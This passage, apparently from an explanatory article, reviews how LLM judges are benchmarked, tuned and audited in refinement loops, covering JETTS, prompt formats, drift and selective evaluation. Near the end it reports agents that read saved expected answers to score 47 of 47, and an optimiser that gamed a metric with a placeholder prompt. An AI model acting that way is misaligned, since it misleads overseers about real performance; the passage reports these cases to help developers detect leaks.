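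Refinement has no natural upper limit, so Zhou and colleagues compare it with two simpler alternatives, the default result and the judge's own reranking result. They divide the refinement result by each of these and report the lower ratio. If refinement is right 59 per cent of the time, the default 60 per cent and reranking 62 per cent, the ratios are 0.98 and 0.95, so the score is 0.95.

The table lists the judges from best to worst at reranking.

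| Judge | Reranking | Beam search | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 0.072 | – |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.047 | 0.943 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 | 0.015 | – |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | −0.083 | 0.966 |
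| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 | 0.976 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

Reranking helped most with following instructions and usually made programming results worse. On two sets of maths problems, no judge reliably beat choosing the generator's most common answer. In beam search, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to score individual steps of maths solutions reached 0.195 and beat every judge.

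Only six judges could write the critiques that refinement needs, and all six scored below 1, meaning that a simpler alternative did better. The score is the lower of two noisy ratios, so it tends to fall below 1 even when all three methods are equally good. Themis's 0.996 is therefore little evidence of harm. It also doesn't show that Themis wrote the best critiques, because Themis was the worst judge at reranking and its refined answers were therefore compared with a weaker alternative.

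Most generators also made few revisions. Llama 3.1 8B made the most, but the judges still picked its original answer more often than any single revision.

### Why model size mattered more on JETTS

Skywork-Critic 8B scored only about 4 points below the 70B version on RewardBench, but its gain on JETTS reranking was less than a quarter as large (0.039 compared with 0.177). A developer who chose the smaller judge to save money, based on the RewardBench scores, could therefore lose most of the reranking gain.

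Zhou and colleagues think style explains much of this difference. Small judges can use style to choose between answers from different models in RewardBench, but JETTS takes all ten answers from the same generator. The judge then has to find the mistake in the reasoning or code, and larger judges are better at this.

The number of answers probably matters too, because a small gap in accuracy on pairs can become a large one when the judge has to choose from many answers. If errors were independent, a judge that is right in 95 per cent of comparisons would rank the best of ten answers above all nine others 63 per cent of the time, while a judge that is right in 91 per cent would do so 43 per cent of the time.

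### Better judgements did not always train better models

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, published in September 2026, compares ways of asking a judge for its verdict. Zhang and colleagues used two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, to train two small generators on medical and scientific questions. They measured the accuracy of the judges' verdicts and the quality of the trained models' answers.

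| Change to the judge | Accuracy of verdicts | Quality of trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Score each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Higher in 3 of 4 settings with the smaller judge, lower in all 4 with the larger | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Give the verdict before the critique | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 settings | Best in 12 of 16 comparisons |
| Check all criteria in one call instead of separately | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Better in 6 of 16 comparisons |

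The mismatch was clearest for the larger judge, whose scores from 0 to 10 were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts but produced better models in seven of eight comparisons. The training method uses differences in score between answers to the same question, so there is no training signal when all the answers tie. The 0-to-10 scale produced fewer ties. Ties are also a problem for a gate that keeps a revision only if it scores higher, so a scale that distinguishes more revisions may be worth a small loss of accuracy.

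Putting the verdict before the critique helped the smaller judge most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict to match it. Checking all the criteria at once took fewer calls but made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list.

These counts are only moderately strong evidence. Many of the differences between trained models were small, and ten wins in 16 comparisons could easily be due to chance. In a follow-up with a 7-billion-parameter generator, the wider scale and the verdict-first format each won three of four comparisons, while checking criteria together won two.

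"Accuracy" here means agreement with stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 voted on which verdicts counted as correct, and GPT-OSS-120B also graded the trained models' answers. It belongs to the same family as one of the judges, so the two may share preferences that people don't have.

### Why revision helped in one study and not the other

Scores rose by 1.1 to 22.8 points across all eight settings in Zhang and colleagues' revision test, but no judge passed the refinement test in JETTS. Several differences between the studies could explain the different results.

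| | JETTS | *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* |
|---|---|---|
| **What revision had to beat** | The default answer and the best of ten | The first draft |
| **What the judge saw** | The question and the answer | The question, the answer and the grading rubric |
| **Revisions** | Up to nine, then the judge picked a version | One, always kept |
| **Tasks** | Maths, programming and instructions | Open-ended medical and scientific questions |
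| **Final scoring** | Mostly known answers and programs | GPT-OSS-120B with the rubric |

The first difference alone could change the conclusion. In Zhang and colleagues' study, having the judge pick the best of four fresh answers raised scores by 7.8 points on average. A revision that gained 1.1 points would pass their test, but it would probably fail a test that also required it to beat the best of four fresh answers picked by the judge.

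The rubric gave their judge another advantage. The call that wrote the feedback did not see the rubric, but the judge had already used it to choose what to improve. That choice was therefore based on what the grader would reward, while the judges in JETTS had to find the faults themselves.

The tasks probably made revision easier as well. A medical answer can gain points just by adding a missing warning, while a wrong maths answer gains nothing until the generator finds and corrects the error. The generators in the revision test were also fairly small, at 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so their first drafts left more room for improvement than those of the 70-billion-parameter models in JETTS.

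Zhang and colleagues' judges were also newer than those in JETTS, which may account for some of the gains. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. A useful next test would be to hide the rubric from the judge and compare its revisions with the best of several fresh answers.

### What a benchmark for a gate would need

A benchmark for validating a gate, the judge that accepts or rejects each revision, would need successive versions of the same text. RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and PPE mostly compare answers that models wrote separately, so their pairs don't show whether a judge detects that a revision improved the ending but dropped an earlier paragraph. The benchmark should include both accepted and rejected candidates, and the judge should receive the same material it would in the loop.

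A benchmark for judges in refinement loops would need human comparisons from every round. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that an unchanged judge made different errors on successive versions of coding agents, so error rates from an old version did not apply to a new one. An average over all rounds could hide such changes. The paper also cites GAUGE, a 2026 study in which gates promoted the worse of two agents when the two were close in quality.

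Finally, the benchmark's candidate texts would have to come from a loop that had optimised against the judge under test. No fixed set of texts can meet this requirement for every judge, because optimising against different judges produces different faults. The benchmark would have to be a procedure that runs a new loop for each judge and then collects human labels. Judges could also rate candidates from one another's loops. If a judge's ratings matched the human labels on candidates from another judge's loop but not on those from its own, optimisation would be the likely cause of the disagreement.

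Such a benchmark would be expensive. With 100 essays, five rounds and five raters for each comparison, it would need 2,500 human judgements per judge. That would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent between two rounds, but not a fall of 5 points. JETTS has no human comparisons of its successive revisions, and PPE collects human votes on responses that were never revised. Pan and colleagues' essay experiment had both revisions and human judgements of them, and its loop was built around the judge it tested, but it covered only 23 essays and had no gate.

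## Tuning the judge and rechecking it while the loop runs

No public benchmark tests a judge over the course of a loop, so developers have to tune and test the judge on the loop's own revisions. Tuning usually means rewriting the judge's prompt until its verdicts match more of the human labels. This is also a refinement loop, in which the prompt is the text being revised and agreement with the human labels is the score, and it can go wrong in the same ways.

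### Three sets of labels

The usual precaution is to divide the labelled items into three sets. The judge's prompt quotes items from the example set, with their labels, to show the judge what people want. The developer tries each version of the prompt on the development set, reads the cases where the judge disagrees with the human labels, and revises the prompt. The developer uses the test set only once, after the prompt is final.

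*Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions for checking judges, recommends about 100 labelled items, half good and half bad. Between 10 and 20 of them become examples, and the rest are divided between a development set and a test set. The developer revises the prompt until sensitivity and specificity both exceed 90 per cent on the development set. The final check is still rough with 40 test items. If the judge rejects 18 of the 20 bad ones, the 95 per cent interval for its specificity runs from 70 to 97 per cent.

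Repeated tuning overfits because of the winner's curse. Suppose ten versions of a prompt each agree with people on 80 per cent of all possible items. If their errors are unrelated, the highest score among the ten will average about 89 per cent on a development set of 40 items. Real versions share many errors, which reduces this effect. But developers also write rules to fix particular disagreements, and such a rule may help with only one item.

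Agreement can also rise because the human's standards change. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a consultant's guide, describes a judge that reached over 90 per cent agreement with one expert after three revisions. The expert noticed inconsistencies in his own decisions when he read the judge's critiques. Reading the critiques may have improved his labels, but it may also have drawn them towards the judge's.

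Expert labels are often so scarce that even a proper split between tuning and test examples provides little evidence. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had 30 answers that five experts had each scored on four qualities. They drew examples for the prompt from 20 answers and tested it on the other ten. Agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86, on a measure that gives half credit for being one step out. With four scores for each of the ten answers, the maximum was 40 points, so the whole gain was 2.5 points. They had also used all 30 answers to choose Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, so the test was not fully independent.

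A developer who needs to check many prompts against protected labels can make each check stricter. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) does this for judges that block malicious requests. Its simpler method creates a fixed pool of prompts using training data, tests them on separate certification data, and divides the permitted chance of wrongly passing a prompt by the number of prompts. By its formula, a single prompt must catch 59 out of 59 attacks to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses at most 5 per cent of attacks. If the pool has 20 prompts, a prompt must catch 117 out of 117 to show the same.

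Their second method lets the search respond to certification results but limits how much information it gets from them. A program reports either a rounded version of the certification result or that the estimate from the training data held up. Each report uses up part of a fixed allowance, and the search stops when the allowance runs out.

### Six rounds of tuning on 54 repositories

Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (September 2026) describes in detail how tuning a judge mostly failed. The judge scored 54 software repositories from 1 to 5, and Wahi changed its prompt over six rounds.

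| Round | Prompt | Exact matches with labels | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 of 54 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 25 of 54 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 of 54 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for similar leaks in user interfaces | 23 of 54 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Same rubric, but reasons before the score | 28 of 54 | 0.57 |

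Wahi concludes that rewriting the rubric achieved nothing and that changing the order of the output worked. The first conclusion is well supported for this judge. The second rests on only five more exact matches than in round five and three more than with the original prompt. Even if the new order lost none of the earlier matches, chance would produce a five-to-nil split about 6 per cent of the time. The drop in average error is more encouraging. But Zhang and colleagues often got the most accurate verdicts by putting the verdict first, so developers should test the order on their own judge.

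Senior engineers scored 15 repositories and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used that model to label the other 39. For most of the set, the table therefore measures how well one model agrees with another.

This also complicates Wahi's clearest example of overfitting. A prompt tuned on a small subset matched 80 per cent of the subset's labels but only 51.9 per cent of the full set's. The paper gives the size of the subset as 15 repositories in one place and 10 in another. Because the full set includes the subset, the prompt must have matched only 41 to 45 per cent of the labels for the remaining repositories. If the subset was the 15 that engineers had scored, as the description suggests, the source of the labels changed along with the repositories, so some of the drop may come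 from the second model's labels.

In an earlier prototype, the automatic optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving scores. The software that read its replies filled in a 3 each time, which happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system promoted the placeholder prompt. A developer can prevent this by counting unreadable replies as failures.

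The rise from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent described earlier comes from the same group of systems, but the optimiser had rewritten the prompt of the agent under evaluation, so the rise was not an improvement in a judge. A better match between agent and judge is not evidence that the judge agrees with people.

Wahi's account covers ten sets of test cases, nine of them in contract and compliance review, and all the models came from one family. Most results come from single runs, most sets had fewer than 20 cases, and the systems are not public. The account is good evidence that these failures happen in real loops, but it can't show how often they happen elsewhere.

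### When the data change

A judge can also lose accuracy after tuning because the work it rates has changed. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500-item streams of customer-service chatbot conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias and toxicity. A program retuned the judge's prompt at set points. The researchers abruptly changed the mix of ratings after item 214, and the next retuning came after item 265.

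The table shows the judge's average error on one type of stream for four of the twelve combinations they tested. The figures in brackets show how much lower the error was than with the untuned prompt, so a negative figure means tuning made the judge worse.

| Judge and tuning method | Before the change | Just after | After the next retuning | End of stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rewriting the rubric | 0.37 (58%) | 0.66 (−12%) | 0.69 (11%) | 0.52 (25%) |
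| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA, then choosing examples | 0.41 (51%) | 0.49 (21%) | 0.51 (26%) | 0.51 (27%) |
| Gemma 4, rewriting the rubric | 0.34 (59%) | 1.04 (−11%) | 0.84 (16%) | 0.59 (39%) |
| Gemma 4, adding rules and examples | 0.35 (59%) | 0.58 (31%) | 0.52 (46%) | 0.47 (51%) |

Across all the streams, every combination lost some of its lead immediately after the change. By the end, each had a clear lead again, though usually a smaller one than before. The rubric-rewriting methods had some of the lowest errors before the change and the highest just after it. Kleinkop and colleagues think those prompts had become too specialised, although the experiment doesn't prove it.

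Retuning the rubric as soon as the average error over 20 conversations reached 0.4 reduced the error over the whole stream to 0.47, from 0.53 on the fixed schedule. With GEPA, the error fell to 0.49 from 0.59. The program could react this quickly only because it immediately received the human rating for every conversation, and a developer with that many ratings would have little need for a judge. Each setting also had only three runs. The mix of conversations changed, but no generator had written them to score well with the judge, so the judge's accuracy may be harder to restore in a refinement loop.

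### Labels from later outcomes

Some work produces labels without anyone rating it. For example, reviewers merge or abandon a code change, and a user publishes or rewrites an essay. But these outcomes often depend on things other than quality.

*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) used merge decisions at Meta to tune a judge of code changes written by an agent. Reviewers had given a reason for abandoning 57 of these changes. In 27 cases they cited a problem visible in the code. The other 30 were duplicates, work that had been replaced, or old changes that a clean-up program had closed. A judge tuned to reject all 57 would learn to reject some good code.

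The researchers had a language model read each change and its outcome, then drop any label it couldn't explain using the information the judge would see. To test this filter, they reversed a quarter of the labels at random. The filter reduced the share of wrong labels only from 25 to 20 per cent. It kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes that they had relabelled as merged, so it did little to remove mistakes that make a judge lenient.

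Retuning on recent outcomes still helped with recent work, but it made the judge less accurate on older work. On 17 held-out current changes, the judge's verdict matched the outcome 13 times, up from 10. On 16 changes from an older version of the agent's workflow, it matched 8 times, down from 12. Even on current work, the retuned judge accepted four of the nine changes that reviewers had abandoned, which is a weak result for a gate.

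Test results are a more dependable outcome, and they can reveal faults that people miss. Two teams of engineers read 36 faulty changes, for about five minutes each, without seeing the tests those changes had failed. One team missed the faults in 33 of them and the other in 32.

In a refinement loop, outcome labels are also missing for rejected revisions, because these never reach the reviewers. A small random sample of them should go to the reviewers anyway, without the judge's verdict attached.

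### Sending uncertain verdicts elsewhere

Human labels are more useful if the judge decides only the cases it is likely to get right. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, introduces a three-step method for this called selective evaluation.

1. **Estimate confidence.** The judge compares the same two texts up to five times, each time after reading a different set of example preferences, as if it were imitating different people. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning text.
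2. **Set a threshold.** On about 500 human-labelled comparisons, a program starts with a very high threshold and gradually lowers it. At each level it calculates a cautious upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people, and it stops before that limit exceeds the permitted rate.
3. **Escalate.** A comparison below the threshold goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a person can decide.

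Suppose the developer wants at least 85 per cent agreement, which allows at most 15 per cent disagreement. At one threshold, the judge is confident about 200 of the labelled comparisons and disagrees with people on 20 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 10 per cent and the upper limit is about 13 per cent, so this threshold is acceptable. At a lower threshold, the judge is confident about 300 comparisons and disagrees on 39. The observed rate is 13 per cent, but the upper limit is about 16 per cent, so the program keeps the higher threshold.

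The guarantee is

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

where λ is the threshold and α is the permitted rate of disagreement. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky set of labels. Jung and colleagues set δ at 0.1.

They tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes with Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which are now old models. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8 per cent of comparisons. With a target of 85 per cent, the three judges together decided 63 per cent of comparisons and met the target in 91 per cent of 1,000 random splits of the data. The other 37 per cent, which tend to be the harder cases, would go to people. Human raters also agreed less with one another on comparisons the system declined (82 per cent, against 90 per cent on the rest), so one person's opinion may not settle them.

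In a refinement loop, the incumbent can stay in place until someone decides whether to replace it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search for evidence before the judge abstains, which could reduce the human workload. The search might show whether the 18 per cent rise in takings was real.

### Why a loop can break the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that new comparisons come from the same source as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The judges still met the 85 per cent target in 91 per cent of splits, although they decided fewer comparisons. But none of those chatbots had revised its answers to satisfy the judges.

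A loop could cause a much larger change. Suppose that 2 of every 100 confident verdicts used to set the threshold wrongly favour an essay with an invented statistic, and the judge is right on 90 of the other 98. Agreement is then 90 per cent. If the loop's revisions raise the number of such verdicts from 2 to 30 in every 100, and the judge is as accurate as before on the other 70, agreement falls to 64 per cent. The threshold doesn't filter out these errors because the judge is just as confident about invented evidence as about real evidence.

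In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) deal with part of the problem while training a model against a judge. As the model's answers change, they give more weight to the labelled items whose judge assessments most resemble those of the current answers. This corrects for a new mix of familiar cases, but it assumes that answers with the same assessment are still about equally good. An invented statistic breaks that assumption, because an assessment of "strong evidence" that meant a better essay in round one may no longer mean that by round five.

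Other proposals respond to warning signs. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) switches to a more cautious threshold after an alarm. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring the judges over a moving window and resetting their thresholds when they drift. Resetting a threshold takes little computation, but it can restore the guarantee only if people have labelled some of the new revisions.

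### An audit for a five-round loop

Suppose a loop revises 200 essays on different topics for five rounds. The developer can audit it as follows, using the blind labelling precautions described earlier.

1. Before the run, save the first drafts and write down the sampling plan and the stopping rule.
2. After each round, draw 20 accepted and 20 rejected candidates at random, and have people compare each with the incumbent it faced.
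3. After round three, have people compare the first draft with the current version for 60 essays.
4. After round five, have new raters compare the first and last versions of every essay that changed.

The labels must stay where neither the generator nor the judge can read them. In one of Wahi's early systems, agents with access to files found saved results that contained the expected answers, and they scored 47 out of 47. Without that access, the same agent scored 68 per cent. The developers noticed because one of the 47 expected answers was wrong in a way that no agent would have reproduced by solving the case itself. Planting a case like this is an easy way to detect a leak.

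The developer has to scale up the counts from step two's samples before calculating error rates. Suppose the loop accepts 40 of 200 candidates in a round, and people prefer 10 of the 20 sampled acceptances and 4 of the 20 sampled rejections. That suggests about 20 improvements among the 40 accepted candidates and 32 among the 160 rejected ones, so the judge's sensitivity is 20 out of 52, or 38 per cent. The raw counts would give 10 out of 14, or 71 per cent.

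Samples of 20 can reveal only large changes between rounds. If people prefer 15 of the 20 accepted candidates in round one and 6 in round five, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but a drop from 15 to 12 easily could be.

The comparison with the first draft is necessary because a text can get worse through a series of steps that each look reasonable, as happened in the *Autoreason* experiment. One possible rule for round three is to stop if the judge's average score has risen but people prefer the current version in no more than 30 of the 60 comparisons. If each comparison has a 40 per cent chance of favouring the current version, this rule stops the loop about 96 per cent of the time. If the chance is 60 per cent, it stops a useful loop about 7 per cent of the time. If the revisions make no difference, the rule lets the loop continue in 45 per cent of cases, so the final comparison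 is still needed.

### How many comparisons are enough

To distinguish a 60 per cent preference for the last version from an even split, the developer needs about 194 independent comparisons:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance (the power) of detecting the preference if it exists. The same formula gives the number for other preferences.

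| Share who prefer the last version | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Each comparison should involve a different essay. If five people compare the same 40 pairs, they produce 200 votes, but votes on the same pair tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 200 votes carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. Pairs on which people see no difference don't count towards the total, so if this happens with a quarter of 200 essays, the remaining 150 can reliably detect only a preference of about 62 per cent or more.

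A smaller audit can detect a strong preference, but it can't show that the loop made no difference. If the last version wins 10 of 20 comparisons, the 95 per cent interval runs from 30 to 70 per cent, so people could clearly prefer either version.

Twenty essays are more useful for finding common faults. If a fifth of the final essays contain an invented statistic, a careful check of 20 has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it finds none, the true share could still be as high as 14 per cent.

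When an audit goes badly, the developer can return to the last version that people preferred and use the audit labels to retune the judge. Those labels then become development data, so the next audit needs different essays. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* recommends repeating the human review periodically and after any important change, such as a new model.
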